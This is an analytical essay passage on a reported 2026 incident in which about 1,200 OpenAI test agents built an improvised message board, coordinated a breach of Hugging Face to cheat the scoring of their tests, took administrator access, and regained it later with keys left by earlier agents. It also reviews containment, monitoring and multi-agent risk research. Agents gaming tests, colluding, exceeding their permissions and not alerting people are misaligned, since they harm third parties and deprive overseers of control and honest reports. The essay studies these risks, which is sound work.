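Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for information about how the test was scored, which might have let them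 pass impossible tasks by cheating.

### Did leaders emerge?

Nobody had given the agents roles, but some began coordinating others within a day. About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes and unfinished projects. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients delegated parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment traceable to the newcomer.

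That is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but far less than command. The same agent played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, which others coordinated. One of them, JAN183411, took on the role after making a technical breakthrough. Orders also explain little about why agents joined. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. It found an interest in the scoring system in 97 of them, and an assignment or division of labour in only 25. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail.

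The agents also developed rules for sharing work. They named owners for shared resources, asked one another to hold off, and allowed vetoes. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, and nobody had written a rule for succession. Another agent looked at how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. The missing agent accepted this when it returned.

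But the rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and some agents ignored requests to hold off. Wijk and colleagues also warn that they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, which may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were.

In Arquilla and Ronfeldt's terms, the agents resembled an all-channel network, because any of them could message any other. But almost all their messages went through the board, as in a hub network, so the board was a more critical node than any agent.

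At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including JAN183411 and the other main coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Many ordinary agents disappeared at the same moment, and the attack had also failed to produce anything useful about the scoring, so the effect of losing the leaders can't be isolated, as with Hezbollah in 2024. The shutdown was not a deliberate strike, since OpenAI did not yet know its agents were involved. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs.

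The remaining agents kept working. On July 13 they gained administrator access to the package store, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted some of its conventions.

### How OpenAI contained the agents

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. On June 27 a security alert led staff to agents already using the package store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling such incidents had not recognized how significant the agents' communication was.

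The next group of agents started at about 21:00 on July 7. Within about 19 hours, agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt store by a different method. The model behind most of them had been trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Erasing the board removed the messages but not the learned behaviour, which was stored in the model's weights.

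Hugging Face ended the attack on July 13 by locking out the remaining agents, and disclosed the breach three days later. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, after another alert, and then contained them in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Stopped the ExploitGym tests, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created |
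| By July 23 | Shut down the known work using the main model's family and locked its weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Found and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI controlled the tests, the computers and the weights, so it did not have to find 1,200 agents one by one. It still took OpenAI nine days to find the last version of a model family that existed only inside the company.

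Records also outlasted the agents that made them. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. An AI can therefore replace another without being a copy of it, if it can read what the earlier one left behind.

The operator's power to stop the agents was therefore little use until somebody noticed the problem and decided to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the estimate concerns an incident OpenAI has already studied, and a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect. OpenAI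 is also building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once.

### One operator's system with many parts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a population in only one of the four senses. There were many instances, but about 95% ran on a single model and nearly all the rest on another, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise attributes the incident primarily to one internal research model. All the agents had the same operator. Each had its own task, but most of those on the board shared the goal of finding a way to fool the scoring system.

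The agents used outside accounts and computers to store files and relay commands, so blocking their access to Hugging Face did not shut them down. But OpenAI could still switch off the models directing the work. The incident is good evidence that a group of AIs can organize itself, change coordinators and survive the loss of its meeting place, yet still have a single point of intervention. It is much less informative about AIs run by many operators. If OpenAI had published the model's weights before July, locking its own copy would not have affected copies elsewhere.

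### Weights that nobody can recall

Developers of open models publish the weights and cannot recall them, so anyone with suitable computers can become an operator. These models have so far been somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates the gap as the time since closed models reached the level open models have now. Its general index combines results from many tests, and its *Open-weight models* gives more recent figures for two narrower abilities.

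| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | General index | 3 months |
| May 29, 2026 | General index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 23, 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 16, 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI puts the four-month lag at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier figure was about 7 points. The larger gaps in the autumn come from different tests, so they do not show that open models have fallen further behind.

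The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range from about 148 to 159. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The ranges overlap so much that the two may be equally capable. Open models may do better on well-known public tests than on unfamiliar work, in which case the true lag is longer.

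If the gap stays at four to seven months, an operator that withdraws a dangerous closed model gains only a few months before people can download a comparable one. A government that wanted to extend that time would have to persuade or compel developers around the world not to publish such models.

But the lag also means that the strongest AIs at any given time belong to a few operators that can switch them off. The claim that no single action could stop a population of AIs is more convincing for older, weaker AIs. Otherwise unrelated operators may also depend on the same chip makers, cloud companies and power supplies.

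### Risks that belong to the group

Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), argue that making each AI safe separately does not make a group of them safe. They distinguish three ways in which a group can fail:

- miscoordination, when AIs that want the same outcome get in one another's way
- conflict, when AIs with different goals harm one another or the people around them
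- collusion, when AIs cooperate in ways that people do not want

The Hugging Face attack was mostly collusion, with some miscoordination when agents ignored requests to hold off. It supports the argument that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. Wijk and colleagues think the agents did things on the board that no agent of similar ability could have done alone, however long it ran. One reason is that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others.

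In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a group of AIs, each with limited skills, that divide up work and trade with one another. A developer that watched only for one very capable model might miss it. The researchers propose keeping such groups inside controlled markets, with auditable records, reputations for the agents, and human oversight.

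Their proposal would in effect create a point of intervention that a loose population might otherwise lack. If agents can trade only through a managed market, whoever runs it can exclude an agent or suspend trading. But it would be difficult to keep agents from dealing with each other outside the market. OpenAI's agents were meant to have no contact with one another, yet they communicated through a software store. Agents belonging to many operators would have far more places to meet.

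### The case for many AIs

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own aims. It could instead be many services that each perform particular tasks, and people could use some of them to check others. In a 2022 essay on collusion, he argues that AIs will find it harder to conspire as they become more numerous and more varied in their training, information and tasks, because a single AI could ruin the plan by reporting it.

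No agent reported the Hugging Face attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, only three to six considered alerting people, although many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million.

The agents were either far less likely than that to report the attack or not independent, and probably both. Most ran on the same model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and some could see no way to contact a person. The incident does not refute Drexler's argument, which is about varied systems, but it does show that numbers alone provide little protection, since instances of one model are far from independent.

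A few agents limited what others did. One refused to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it would be manipulation, and the agent that had asked permission dropped the idea. Training that made such refusals more common and gave agents a way to reach a person might make a large group much harder to corrupt.

Recovery is another reason to prefer many AIs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few developers, partly because this would create single points of failure. They want society to get better at limiting damage and recovering from it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June supports this argument, because its users could switch to other models. If everyone had depended on one AI, a fault in it or an order against it would have cut them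 all off at once.

However, more independent developers means more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each has a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI in a given period. With twenty acting independently, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. Whether that is worse than having one developer depends on how much harm a single failure can do. If the other AIs and their operators can contain it, twenty developers may still be safer than one whose failure would be total. If any one failure could kill millions of people, the added risk matters more than the ability to recover.

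### Can some AIs help against others?

The answer depends partly on whether defenders can use AI effectively. Closed models' lead over open ones helps them because companies can use the best models to find and repair weaknesses before people can download AIs able to exploit them. But a lead of a few months helps only if the owners of vulnerable systems make the repairs in time.

OpenAI's investigation produced a somewhat encouraging result. The company ran its "auto-review" system, in which one model checks another's riskier actions before they happen, on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI was not using it on the agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so the result shows what it might have caught, and people would still have had to respond to its warnings.

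The outside investigators also needed AI, since nobody could have read so many messages and transcripts in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They noticed no specific lies, but could not rule out that it had misled them. Using a model from another developer would be safer, but developers often use similar data and methods, so that model might share some of the same faults.

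A population could also depend heavily on a few popular models. If 95% of its members ran on one closed model, that model's operator could stop nearly all of them, much as an attacker can break up a network by removing its hubs. No single operator could stop every copy of a popular open model, and any flaw the copies shared could also help someone trying to take them over.

### Who could make a promise for the rest?

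As long as operators control their AIs, people who want an agreement can negotiate with the operators. Each company or government might then become a veto player, able to carry on if it disliked the deal, but the parties would be known. People would need to negotiate with the AIs themselves only if some AIs acted outside their operators' control.

The message board gives a rough idea of how difficult that could be. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures might make an order to stop easier to believe, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. Even a valid signature would not oblige any agent to obey.

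Agents sometimes kept promises that nobody could enforce. One agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to postpone it, but apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to honour the commitment. However, that promise was to a fellow agent, and the same group was disobeying instructions from people.

Nobody tried to bargain with the agents, so the incident does not show whether any of them could have committed the others to a deal. Their changing leadership would have been an obstacle to a deal made with the main coordinator on July 9, because other agents were directing most of the work two days later.
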